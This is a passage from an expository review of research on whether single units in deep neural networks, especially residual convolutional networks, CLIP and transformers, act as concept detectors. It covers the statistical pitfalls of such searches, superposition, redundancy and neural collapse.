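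Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several selectivity measures on thousands of AlexNet's hidden units and found that the measures agreed only weakly. They ran the network on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Of 2,239 units in the last hidden layer, 1,487 had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 on their top pictures. The unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11. The correlation between the two measures across units was 0.38, and most other pairs of measures agreed less.

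One unit had high scores for Monarch butterflies, with a precision of 0.98 and an index of 0.92, but 72 of the 1,241 Monarch pictures did not activate it at all, and its activations for the rest were spread over its whole range. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximises informedness, which is recall minus the firing rate on other classes. The unit's highest informedness was 0.82, but they report that over 99% of the pictures above this threshold were not Monarchs. A threshold that let through only the top 60 pictures removed nearly all the false alarms, but it missed 1,182 of the 1,241 Monarchs.

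Rarity explains much of the 99% figure, as it did for the bed unit. Monarchs made up about one in 580 of the pictures, so even a unit that fired on every Monarch and on only 5% of other pictures would have 1,241 hits and about 36,000 false alarms. But rarity doesn't explain the missed butterflies, and no hidden unit did well on both false alarms and misses. At best, a unit responded more strongly to 8% of the pictures in a class than to any picture from other classes.

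Gale and colleagues also tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which showed buses. Of the 100 pictures that most activated the best unit in VGG-16, 53 showed buses. For the best-scoring unit in one version of GoogLeNet, none did. They conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That seems right if a detector must find most examples with few false alarms, but the VGG-16 unit is still highly informative about buses, since 53 in 100 is more than 170 times the rate expected by chance. None of the three networks has skip connections, so the study leaves open whether residual networks do better.

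Even for a single category, the number of units that count as selective depends heavily on the test. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four standard measures of face selectivity to a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. When they treated each position in a channel as its own unit, an index that requires at least twice the response to faces as to other things selected up to 20% of units. The other three measures selected at most 3%. When they reduced each channel to one value, a different measure selected the most, up to 35% of channels. Averaging over positions also gave fewer selective channels than taking the maximum.

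### The best of thousands

Researchers usually score every unit in a layer for every concept on a list and report the best matches. The last stage of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels and Network Dissection has 1,197 concepts, which makes about 2.5 million pairs, and some will score well by chance.

The fewer pictures show a concept, the higher the best unit's AUC is likely to be by chance. Suppose that none of the 2,048 units has anything to do with a concept, that they vary independently, and that only ten of many thousands of test pictures show the concept. The best AUC will typically be about 0.8. With 1,000 pictures of the concept instead of ten, it would be only about 0.53. If the researcher tries 300 concepts with ten pictures each, the best unit-concept pair will typically get close to 0.9. Ten is a realistic number because Bau and colleagues used it as the minimum for a label in their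 collection.

The simplest remedy is held-out data. The researcher chooses the unit, the concept and the threshold on one set of pictures and calculates the score on another, where a pair that matched by luck will score closer to chance. The second set must be new to both the network and the search. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* scored units on images that the network had not trained on, but used those same images to choose the best of 1,825 concepts for each unit. The ImageNet test of the airplane unit is more convincing because those pictures were not used to choose its label.

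Permuting the labels shows how high a score the search can reach by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels among the pictures, repeats the whole search and records the best score, many times over. If the real best score beats 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. This test automatically accounts for the number of pairs, because every shuffled search covers the same number.

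Neither remedy shows that training produced the match. A random filter can respond to pale ovals and so carry some real information about faces, and that match will survive both held-out data and permutation. The right comparison is with an untrained copy of the network, as in the test of the Google face neuron. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many methods, including probing and even causal analyses, can give plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

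The choice of negatives, the pictures without the concept, matters too. Most photographs of beds show bedrooms. A unit that fires on 95% of bedrooms, with or without a bed, and on 2% of other pictures would have an AUC of about 0.965 for beds if the negatives were streets and forests, but only 0.5 if they were all bedrooms without beds. Testing on held-out data would not expose this problem, because new photographs of beds would also mostly show bedrooms. The test set needs negatives that share the concept's usual surroundings, and preferably some beds in unusual places, such as shops or gardens.

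### A search for grandmother cells

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) tests single units with a correction for searching. It uses TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, so the result applies to convolutional residual networks only by analogy. TabPFN received records of emergency department visits to a Boston hospital, with 64 features such as heart rate and previous admissions, and predicted four outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of those two events, and admission to hospital. The concepts were diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, from 24 broad groups to 5,684 specific diagnoses. TabPFN was not given these codes as labels to predict.

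The network has 12 layers with 192 values each, which makes 2,304 units. For each unit i and concept j, Knauer and Rodner first estimated the mutual information, then calculated two scores:

surprisal(i, j) = −ln(share of units with at least as much information about j as unit i)

selectivity(i, j) = surprisal(i, j) / (sum of unit i's surprisals over all concepts)

Surprisal measures how a unit ranks among the others for one concept, and selectivity is the share of the unit's total surprisal that comes from that concept. A selectivity of 1 would mean the unit stands out for one concept and no other.

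Surprisal is based on rank, so it does not measure how informative a unit is. Barring ties, the top unit for any concept gets the maximum, ln 2,304 = 7.74, even if it carries almost no information. We therefore learn nothing about TabPFN from some pairs reaching 7.74. Selectivity also depends on the list of concepts, and as Knauer and Rodner note, it tends to be higher when the list is short.

Most units scored low on both measures. For each task, Knauer and Rodner picked the pair with the best combination of both measures and tested its significance, correcting for the number of pairs.

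| Task | Layer | Diagnostic group | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | 12 | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | 8 | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | 9 | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | 1 | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

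Two of the four pairs were significant, and no selectivity in the whole search exceeded 0.73. Knauer and Rodner call this moderate selectivity and say they could not identify "grandmother cells", units that respond almost exclusively to one concept. They argue, however, that a simple search can sometimes find interpretable neurons without more elaborate methods. Their search beat two probing methods on both scores, but it could not have done worse, because it examined every pair using the same scores on which the methods were compared.

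The p-values need some caution because they assume that units are independent of one another and that concepts are too, although units in one network share inputs and diagnoses overlap. Surprisal's rank of 6.13 means that about four other units carried more information about congenital malformations than the "best" one, which was chosen because it stood out for little else.

The same group addressed some of these problems a few months later in *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026). *ConceptTracer* replaced surprisal with normalised mutual information, which, unlike surprisal, reflects how informative a unit is. It also replaced the theoretical p-values with permutation tests. These shuffle all the diagnoses together, so that related codes stay related, and compare each real score with the best score from each shuffle. Diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases were left out. In a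 newer TabPFN with 24 layers, fewer than 1% of units were significantly informative about, and selective for, particular concepts.

The best pairs now involved heart failure, depression, obesity and several other conditions. Congenital malformations and transport accidents were still on the list but no longer appeared in the best pairs. Knauer and colleagues had changed the network, the data preparation and the scores at once, so we cannot tell which change removed those two groups.

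## Which concepts have been found in single units of deep residual layers

In TabPFN, a transformer, the best units were only moderately selective for any one diagnosis. Researchers have found more convincing concept units in convolutional residual networks. Network Dissection is still the broadest search of those networks, and it labels each unit with the concept whose outlined regions best match the unit's activation map.

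### Objects in a 152-layer network

Bau and colleagues dissected two versions of ResNet-152, one trained to classify objects in ImageNet and the other to classify scenes in Places365, a collection of 1.6 million photographs. They counted each network's "unique detectors", the number of different concepts that at least one unit in the last convolutional layer matched with an IoU above 0.04. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet-161, which has even more connections between layers, and it ranked second. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on objects, probably because a scene contains several objects and detecting them helps to identify the scene.

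An IoU threshold of 0.04 requires little overlap: if a unit's active region and the labelled region are the same size, about 8% of each lies inside the other. The best units overlap much more. In the ResNet and the DenseNet trained on Places365, Zhou and colleagues found bus and airplane units with an IoU above 0.25, which means more than 40% overlap under the same assumption. Places365 has labels for airfields and bus stations but not for airplanes or buses, so training rewarded these networks for detecting the vehicles only insofar as it helped them recognise scenes.

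Units are spread unevenly across concepts, which the number of unique detectors does not show. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that as many as 37 units in the ResNet match "airplane", while about three quarters of the concepts on the list match no unit. The 37 units need not be duplicates, since Zhou and colleagues found that units for the same object can respond to examples that look quite different. Across object classes in ResNet-152, the correlation between the number of units and their average IoU was only 0.08, so objects with more units did not tend to have better ones.

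The number of detectors also depends on how the network was trained. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) compared an ordinary 34-layer residual network with one trained under a constraint that makes its channels less alike. The constrained network had more detectors at every layer, so we can't infer what the architecture can do from a low count in one residual network.

Bau and colleagues showed that rotating AlexNet's axes removed most of the matches between units and concepts, which suggested that single units are special. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports the opposite result from a similar test inside the residual blocks of a ResNet-50, where the percentage of interpretable units tended to rise as the axes were rotated away from the network's own. This is surprising because ReLU acts separately on each channel inside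 a block and so ought to favour single coordinates.

Part of the conflict may arise because Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts, while the ResNet-50 test measured the share of units that match any concept. If rotation turned many specialised channels into mixtures that all roughly match "sky", the share could rise while the number of distinct concepts fell, though this is only a guess. The bus and airplane units remain good evidence that some residual units track objects, but the ResNet-50 result weakens the general claim that a network's own units match concepts better than mixtures of units do.

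### People, places and written words

The most striking examples of single units that encode concepts come from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP has a residual convolutional network for images and a transformer for text. The two networks learn to produce similar outputs for an image and its caption, and dissimilar outputs for an image and another image's caption.

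Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the final convolutional layer of the image network in four CLIP models, concentrating on an enlarged ResNet-50 called RN50-x4. One unit responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him, to spiders, and to pictures of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with the epilepsy patient's Halle Berry neuron, which had also responded to its subject in photographs, drawings and writing. For contrast, they showed that a person detector in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

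Training on captions is the likely reason for this range. A still from a Spider-Man film, a Spider-Man comic and a poster with his name on it may all have captions that mention him, so the image network does better in training if it represents them in a similar way. An experimental version of CLIP that learned to predict captions word by word had similar features, which suggests that the captions matter more than the method of matching them to images.

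To estimate how common interpretable units are, Goh and colleagues sampled 50 from this layer and judged each by eye, using the images and words that activated it most strongly and synthetic images made to activate it. They called 76% interpretable, with a margin of error from 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and 6% made no sense to them. The 76% includes units for colours or art styles, so it is not the share of units that respond to photographs, drawings and names alike.

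To count place units, the researchers turned English words into images and found the five words that most activated each unit. All five were geographic for 64 units, or 2.5% of the layer, which implies a total of about 2,560 units. Looser definitions of a place unit gave 4% to 8%. Many place units also responded to the right part of an unlabelled world map, so they respond to more than written words.

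The most careful check of a single unit was of the one for Donald Trump, the only person for whom the team found a unit in every CLIP model. They labelled about 650 images that excited the unit to different degrees. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images related to Trump. This is high precision at an extreme threshold, but it doesn't measure how many pictures of Trump fall below that threshold. The unit also responded, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence, so it is highly informative about Trump but doesn't respond only to him.

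Most of the people CLIP recognises have no unit of their own. OpenAI described a similar case in its announcement of the work. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit, and the city did not seem to break down into units for "California" and "city" either. They suspect that CLIP represents it as a direction that combines units, or as something more complicated.

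Even so, a few units can be enough to classify images well above chance. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a classifier that used only three CLIP units per ImageNet class on average. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Many of the units represented concepts broader than a single class. For example, a bird unit counted as evidence for eagles, magpies and albatrosses.

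### Faces, with and without captions

Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, tested more directly how captions affect single units. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained a copy further to produce both the class of each picture and a numerical summary of its caption. Both networks classified about 76.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

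They showed each network 144 pictures from each of four categories (faces, bodies, places and written words), along with 144 scrambled pictures to control for simple visual features. They used half the pictures to find units that responded significantly more to one category than to every other, and the other half to confirm and measure the preference. They counted each position in a channel as a separate unit, so the output of the last block has about 100,000 units. The table gives the share of these that were selective.

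| Category | ResNet-50 | Copy trained with captions |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Written words | 1.23% | 6.32% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |

Training with captions was therefore associated with more selective units, but those units were less exclusive. The selectivity index, which compares average responses, was lower in the later layers of the copy. CLIP's own ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. The copy is the better comparison because CLIP also learned from different pictures. However, the copy had extra training that the original did not, which may explain some of the change.

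"Selective" is a modest claim here. With 72 pictures per category, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation is enough to pass a significance test. That difference corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.6, so a unit could qualify as face-selective and still be a poor face detector. Lu and Wang also did not test an untrained network. This matters because others have reported face-selective units in untrained networks, as Wang, Cao and colleagues note in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (2022).

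Wang and colleagues looked for units that distinguish one person from another. Their main network, a VGG-16 trained to recognise faces, has no skip connections, so it serves only as a comparison for the residual case. They showed it 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and called a unit identity-selective if its average response differed significantly between people. Some of these units responded selectively to one person and others to several. In the two layers before the output, 24.9% and 36.5% of the units that responded to several people did so for faces that lay close together in the network's representation.

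The team compared the network with 667 neurons from eight patients; 76 of the neurons were identity-selective. From the later convolutional layers on, the network had a larger share of single-person units than the patients' brains did. The team also compared the distances between pairs of faces in the network with those in neural recordings. The match with the human recordings was closest at the network's output, while the match with recordings from a monkey's visual cortex weakened in the last layers. These similarities are between whole populations, so they don't show that any artificial unit works like a particular neuron in the brain.

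### A nearly perfect unit

A strict test would require a concept unit to detect nearly every example of the concept, with few false alarms, in data not used to choose the unit. None of Network Dissection, the work on CLIP, and Lu and Wang's comparison reports a residual convolutional unit that passes this test. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest case, which comes from a language model.

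An MLP neuron in the transformer Pythia-6.9B responds to JavaScript code. Dravid and colleagues found it using general text, then tested it on a separate collection of functions in several programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's activation and selected from the top until they had 16 million tokens (pieces of text), the amount of JavaScript in the collection. The selection's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98, compared with 0.06 for a random selection. The model was not trained with programming-language labels.

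The result is impressive, but the researchers set the cut-off knowing how much JavaScript the data contained, and they chose this neuron to show what is possible. A second neuron that also activated on JavaScript scored only 0.09, barely better than chance. Qualitative examples suggest that it responded to web code more broadly.

The first neuron, unlike the second, is a "Rosetta neuron", one that recurs in independently trained models. Dravid and colleagues found such neurons by running the same inputs through two models, correlating every neuron in one with every neuron in the other, and keeping the pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match. The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so ten times as many neurons gave three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share of the total fell by half or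 more. Untrained networks showed no such trend.

Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models, while other neurons stayed mixed or became more mixed. In vision transformers, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly showed a single coherent feature. The share of neurons that passed rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others. These top images show little about what activates a neuron less strongly, so this is weaker evidence than the JavaScript test.

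Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as competition for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance, so that the feature at rank r has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score s, which is high if some neuron responds mainly to that feature. Making a feature cleaner helps less and less as s rises, and the total isolation available grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The best way to share it out is:

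s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 otherwise

Here r₀ is the rank beyond which features are not isolated at all and remain in superposition. If β is 2 and r₀ is 10, the fifth feature has an isolation score of 3 and the twelfth has a score of 0. With about four and a half times as many neurons, r₀ rises to 20, the fifth feature's score rises to 15, and the twelfth's rises to about 1.8. A larger network therefore isolates important features more and begins to isolate new ones, but r₀ grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

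The model assumes that isolating a feature in a single neuron is useful, so it can explain how many features get clean neurons but not why a network would favour single neurons over mixtures. Dravid and colleagues also studied only transformers, and it is an open question whether the same law holds for the channels of a convolutional residual network.

### Why these units appear late

Concepts have been found in deep layers partly because researchers look there. Bau and colleagues compared architectures by their last convolutional layers, and Goh and colleagues also studied the last one. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) applied Network Dissection to each network's final convolutional layer, on the grounds that it holds the most high-level concepts, and added the second-to-last layer only for ResNet-152.

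The trend nevertheless holds in networks where researchers checked every layer. Zhou and colleagues asked people to describe the units of an AlexNet trained on scenes, then asked other people whether the descriptions fitted. The table shows how many units had a description that the second group confirmed.

| Layer | Units | Colour | Texture | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
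| 2 | 256 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

The share of object units rises from 2% in the first layer to 45% in the fifth, while the share of colour units falls from 38% to 5%. In a ResNet-152 trained on scenes, Zhou and colleagues likewise found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers they sampled.

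Width cannot explain the trend in AlexNet, because the fifth layer has the largest share of object units despite being narrower than the third and fourth. The last three convolutional layers of VGG-16 are equally wide, yet *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* finds that units for object parts are most varied in the first of the three and units for whole objects in the last. But width does affect the number of concepts. When Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units, many more detectors appeared, though widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts. Since the last stage of a ResNet is also its widest, some of its lead in detector counts probably comes from width.

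Closeness to the labels explains more, although late units need not detect the labeled concepts themselves. The AlexNet in the table was trained to classify scenes, but its fifth layer had 114 object units and only 21 scene units. What late units detect does seem to depend on what is useful for predicting the labels. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, a unit for white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows. Only 139 of the layer's 256 units kept their concept. Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving image puzzles, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

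The face network's labels were identities, and Wang and colleagues attribute the rise of identity-selective units in the late layers to their closeness to the output. Yet a classifier that read all of a layer's units identified people about equally well from each of the last five layers, even though the share of selective units differed greatly between them. The final layers apparently changed the number of units carrying identity information more than the amount of information. CLIP had no fixed list of labels, but its captions named people and places, so a Trump unit is less surprising than a bus unit in a network trained only on scenes.

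Object units are scarce in early layers, and the best explanation is that detecting an object takes several steps. A unit in the first layers receives input from only a small patch of the image, and a network can combine wheels and windows into a bus only after it has detected them. The order in which parts and objects appear in VGG-16 fits this explanation, as does Fel and colleagues' finding that complex features form gradually over the blocks of a ResNet-50.

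In Lu and Wang's ordinary ResNet-50, the share of category-selective units rose with depth and then fell in the later layers, but it kept rising in the copy trained with captions. The number of steps alone doesn't explain the fall, because a residual network could compute a face unit once and let the skip path carry it to the end. The training tasks also differed: captions can mention faces and written words, which were not among the ImageNet labels. Most likely, the number of steps limits how early a unit for a concept can appear, and the training task influences whether it lasts to the final layers.

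## How a concept can be spread over many units and still be readable from one

The face network of Wang and colleagues showed that the number of selective units in a layer is a poor guide to how much information the layer holds about a concept. A single unit that detects the concept well is also a poor guide to how the layer stores that information. A unit can have a near-perfect AUC for beds even when the layer represents beds across all its units. This may happen because many units carry the same signal, because the unit also responds to other features but these rarely appear, or because the layer separates pictures with beds from other pictures so widely that almost any unit shows the difference.

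### Many units with the same signal

Suppose 50 of a layer's 512 units respond to beds, each with independent noise. A unit's separation is the difference between its average activations with and without a bed, divided by the standard deviation of its noise. If each unit has a separation of 2, its AUC is about 0.92. Averaging four units halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the separation rises to 4 and the AUC to 0.998. A researcher who reports the best of the 50 has found a real bed detector, but without that unit, any of the other 49 could still be used to detect beds.

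Late layers of residual networks do have a looser kind of redundancy. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) trained wide 28-layer residual networks, then kept a random group of units in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero without retraining. On CIFAR-10, about 100 of 512 units were enough to classify nearly every training picture correctly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, about 200 of 1,024 were enough. Beyond these group sizes, extra units reduced the test error at the rate expected from averaging independent measurements.

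A weighted sum of the units in such a group could also predict the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. Doimo and colleagues call these groups clones. The 512-unit layer has room for only about five clones, so the result does not mean that each unit has a duplicate. Clones appeared only when the team trained the network until it made no errors on its training pictures and used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

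How redundant a layer's units are also depends on the task. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained new probes on random subsets of the 2,048 units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They looked for the smallest subset that kept 90% of the accuracy of a probe trained on all the units. A tenth of the units was enough for CIFAR-10 and for classifying 37 breeds of pet, but CIFAR-100 required half, and classifying 102 kinds of flower required four fifths. Different random subsets of the same size gave nearly the same accuracy, so the redundancy was not confined to one part of the layer.

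The flower results suggest that fine distinctions are encoded with less redundancy than coarse ones. When the team retrained the network with a narrower layer, redundancy fell substantially, which fits the idea that a wide layer has more units than it needs. A "bed" unit in the widest stage of a ResNet is therefore more likely to have duplicates than one in a narrow layer.

### Units that several features share

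A small example of superposition has three features but only two units, so the features have to use overlapping directions:

| Picture contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| bed | 1 | 0 |
| dog | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| car | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three directions are 120 degrees apart, which is as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. A decoder scores each feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers and adding the products. A bed alone gives scores of 1 for bed and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU turns the negative scores into zero. If a picture contains a bed and a dog, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87. The scores are then 0.5 for bed, 0.5 for dog and −1 for car, so the decoder is right again. But if all three are present, the activations cancel out and are the same as for a picture with none of them. The scheme therefore works only if features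 are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

As long as no picture contains all three objects, unit 1 is positive whenever there is a bed and never otherwise. Its AUC for beds is 1. It is still not dedicated to beds, because it outputs 1 for a bed alone, 0.5 for a bed with a dog or a car, and −1 for a dog with a car. If we turn all three directions by 30 degrees, the decoder works as well as before, but neither unit can settle by itself whether there is a bed. (Negative values like these can occur on a pre-activation residual stream, but not after a ReLU.)

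Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the general version of this model in 2022:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present, and each column of W is one feature's direction, so Wx gives the activations. Multiplying by Wᵀ compares the activations with every direction. The term b is usually a small negative correction that removes false traces of absent features, and x̂ is the recovered list. The Anthropic team trained W and b to make x̂ as close as possible to x. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* sets the easier goal of using x̂ to identify which features are present, and treats each feature as either on or off. This makes it possible to prove how many features can be on at once.

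The answer depends on whether the decoder must cope with every combination or only with most. If n features have directions that overlap little and are spread evenly over d units, the decoder will very probably succeed on a random combination of up to roughly d/log n features. A guarantee for every combination is much harder to give. The best-behaved arrangements are equiangular tight frames, in which all pairs of directions overlap by the same, smallest possible amount. When n is greater than d + 1, the number of features they can always handle is

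k = ⌊½⌈√(d(n − 1)/(n − d))⌉⌋

where the inner brackets round up and the outer ones round down. For 50 features in 25 units, k is 3, though the paper illustrates the same case with a combination of six that the decoder recovers correctly.

Sparsity also makes a shared unit look dedicated to one concept. Suppose a unit fires for every bed and every tandem bicycle. Its AUC for beds is 0.995 if tandem bicycles appear in 1% of the pictures without beds, and 0.75 if they appear in half of them. Rare features are the safest for a network to store together and the most likely to be missing from a test set.

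### A strong signal leaks into every unit

A unit can also be a good detector without being special. Let D be the distance between the average points for pictures with and without a bed, in the space whose axes are a layer's d units. Pictures scatter around their group's average with standard deviation s in every direction.

The difference between the two averages has one component for each unit, Δ₁ to Δ_d, and by Pythagoras' theorem

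Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δ_d² = D²

The average of these d squares is D²/d, so a typical unit sees a difference of D/√d. Dividing by its noise gives its separation:

separation = D/(s√d)

To turn this into an AUC, take one picture with a bed and one without, and subtract the second activation from the first. If the noise is normally distributed, so is the result. Its mean is the separation times s, and its standard deviation is s√2, because the variances of the two pictures add up. The AUC is the probability that the result is positive:

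AUC = Φ(separation/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An observer who can read the whole layer would instead measure along the line that joins the two averages, where the separation is D/s. That is √d times what a typical unit gets, or about 23 times for 512 units.

The table gives results for 512 units whose axes have no special relation to beds. The best unit has a separation about 3.2 times the typical one, simply because there are 512 to choose from.

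| D/s | AUC of a typical unit | AUC of the best unit | AUC of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.69 | above 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

In the bottom row, a researcher could pick almost any unit and conclude that it is a bed neuron. The middle row is more worrying because it looks more like a discovery. Most units have mediocre scores and one reaches 0.98, but the layer has no unit dedicated to beds. Testing that unit on held-out pictures would not reveal the mistake, because the unit does carry the signal.

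"Typical" here means the root mean square, and individual units vary around it. With D/s at 100, half the units would have an AUC above 0.98, but about 8% would be below 0.62. Real layers also break the assumptions, because their noise is larger in some directions than others and a ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero. The figures show what an ordinary unit could do and are not predictions for a particular network.

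If we measure only how units respond to beds, we can't distinguish a bed signal that leaks into every unit from copies of that signal in every unit. When the pictures show other things too, copies still rise and fall together, while units that share only the leaked signal each respond to their own mixture of features, so their activations are barely correlated.

### Why late layers separate classes so widely

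A D/s of 100 may seem far-fetched, but training pushes the last layer of a classifier in that direction. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks after they had stopped making errors on their training pictures. They used three architectures, among them residual networks of 18, 50 and 152 layers, and seven sets of images. They found four changes, which they call neural collapse:

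- The last-layer activations for pictures of one class draw together until they almost coincide with the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the average of all classes, become equally long and equally far apart.
- The weights that the final classifier uses for each class line up with that class's average.
- The classifier ends up choosing whichever class has the nearest average.

For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages approaches −1/(C − 1). With three classes the limit is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees, which gives the same triangle as in the bed, dog and car example. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* nevertheless treats collapse and superposition as different phenomena. In the definition that Papyan and colleagues use, the layer has at least as many units as there are classes, so classes don't have to share units.

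As the scatter within classes shrinks, s approaches zero and D/s grows without limit. Any unit on which two classes have different averages will eventually separate them perfectly. But the definition fixes the arrangement of the averages only up to rotation, so it allows a local code, in which each class has its own unit, as well as most other orientations, in which each class is spread over all the units.

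Separating one class from 999 others is harder than separating two classes, but collapse can still produce a unit that does it perfectly. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes and 2,048 units, collapse is complete, and the orientation is random. Every picture of a class then gives a unit the same value, and on each unit some class has the highest value. Since there are about twice as many units as classes, each class has the highest value on about two units on average, and about 87% of classes have it on at least one. On such a unit, every picture of the class ranks above every picture of the other classes, so the AUC is 1. However, the unit has a different value for each of the other 999 classes, and the second-highest value may be close to the highest.

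Collapse is never this complete in practice. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes it as a matter of degree, beginning before the training errors vanish and continuing gradually afterwards. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists the number of parameters, the training loss and the optimisation process among the conditions that later work has linked to it. More importantly, Papyan and colleagues measured the scatter on training pictures. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that an 18-layer residual network did not collapse in this way on CIFAR-10 test pictures, and that in several settings stronger collapse on the training set went with worse performance on new data. A unit's AUC on the training set may therefore be largely due to collapse, and may be lower on new pictures.

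Collapse also affects only the classes in the training labels. If a scene classifier collapsed completely, all bedroom images would have the same last-layer activations, whether or not they showed a bed. A unit in that layer could then detect beds only by detecting bedrooms. The bus and airplane units in networks trained on scenes are harder to explain as scene units, because their activation maps overlapped the vehicles themselves.

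### Identity, gender and viewpoint in a face network

A residual network trained to recognise faces shows that the same set of units can carry different concepts in different ways. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) studied a 101-layer network that was trained on 5.7 million pictures of 58,020 people and summarises each face in 512 units. They tested it on about 22,000 pictures of 3,531 people, deleting units at random and repeating each test with 50 random selections. The journal version is *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021).

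The AUC for identification is the probability that the network represents two pictures of the same person as more similar than two pictures of different people.

| Units kept | AUC for identification |
|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

It hardly mattered which units remained. Each unit seems to contribute its own clues rather than copy the others, since 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were below 0.17 in size. Differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in a unit's activation on average, and for at least 65% in every unit. Chance alone would produce around 16%, because there were so many people and only about six pictures of each, so the 69% is inflated but still very high.

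Gender and viewpoint explained much less of a unit's variation, averaging 0.45% and 0.20% respectively. With all 512 units, a classifier got the gender right for 91.1% of pictures, and another estimated the angle of the head to within 7.35 degrees. Gender accuracy fell gradually as the team removed units, while viewpoint accuracy fell much faster. Accurate viewpoint estimates required nearly half the units, and estimates from 32 units were no better than chance.

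Gender closely fits the pattern of leakage. A unit for which gender explains 0.45% of the variation has a separation of about 0.14, which gives an AUC of only 0.54. If 512 such units have independent noise, their combined separation is √512 times larger, about 3.1. A classifier with a threshold halfway between the two averages would then be right about 94% of the time, close to the 91.1% that Parde and colleagues measured. Someone checking these units one by one would not have found a gender neuron, even though the layer as a whole indicates gender quite reliably.

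The team reports that 71.5% of units significantly separated the genders and 54.7% the viewpoints. The gender figure is probably too high, because the test treats every picture as independent even though all pictures of one person share a gender. But the averages still show that identity is represented far more strongly in each unit.

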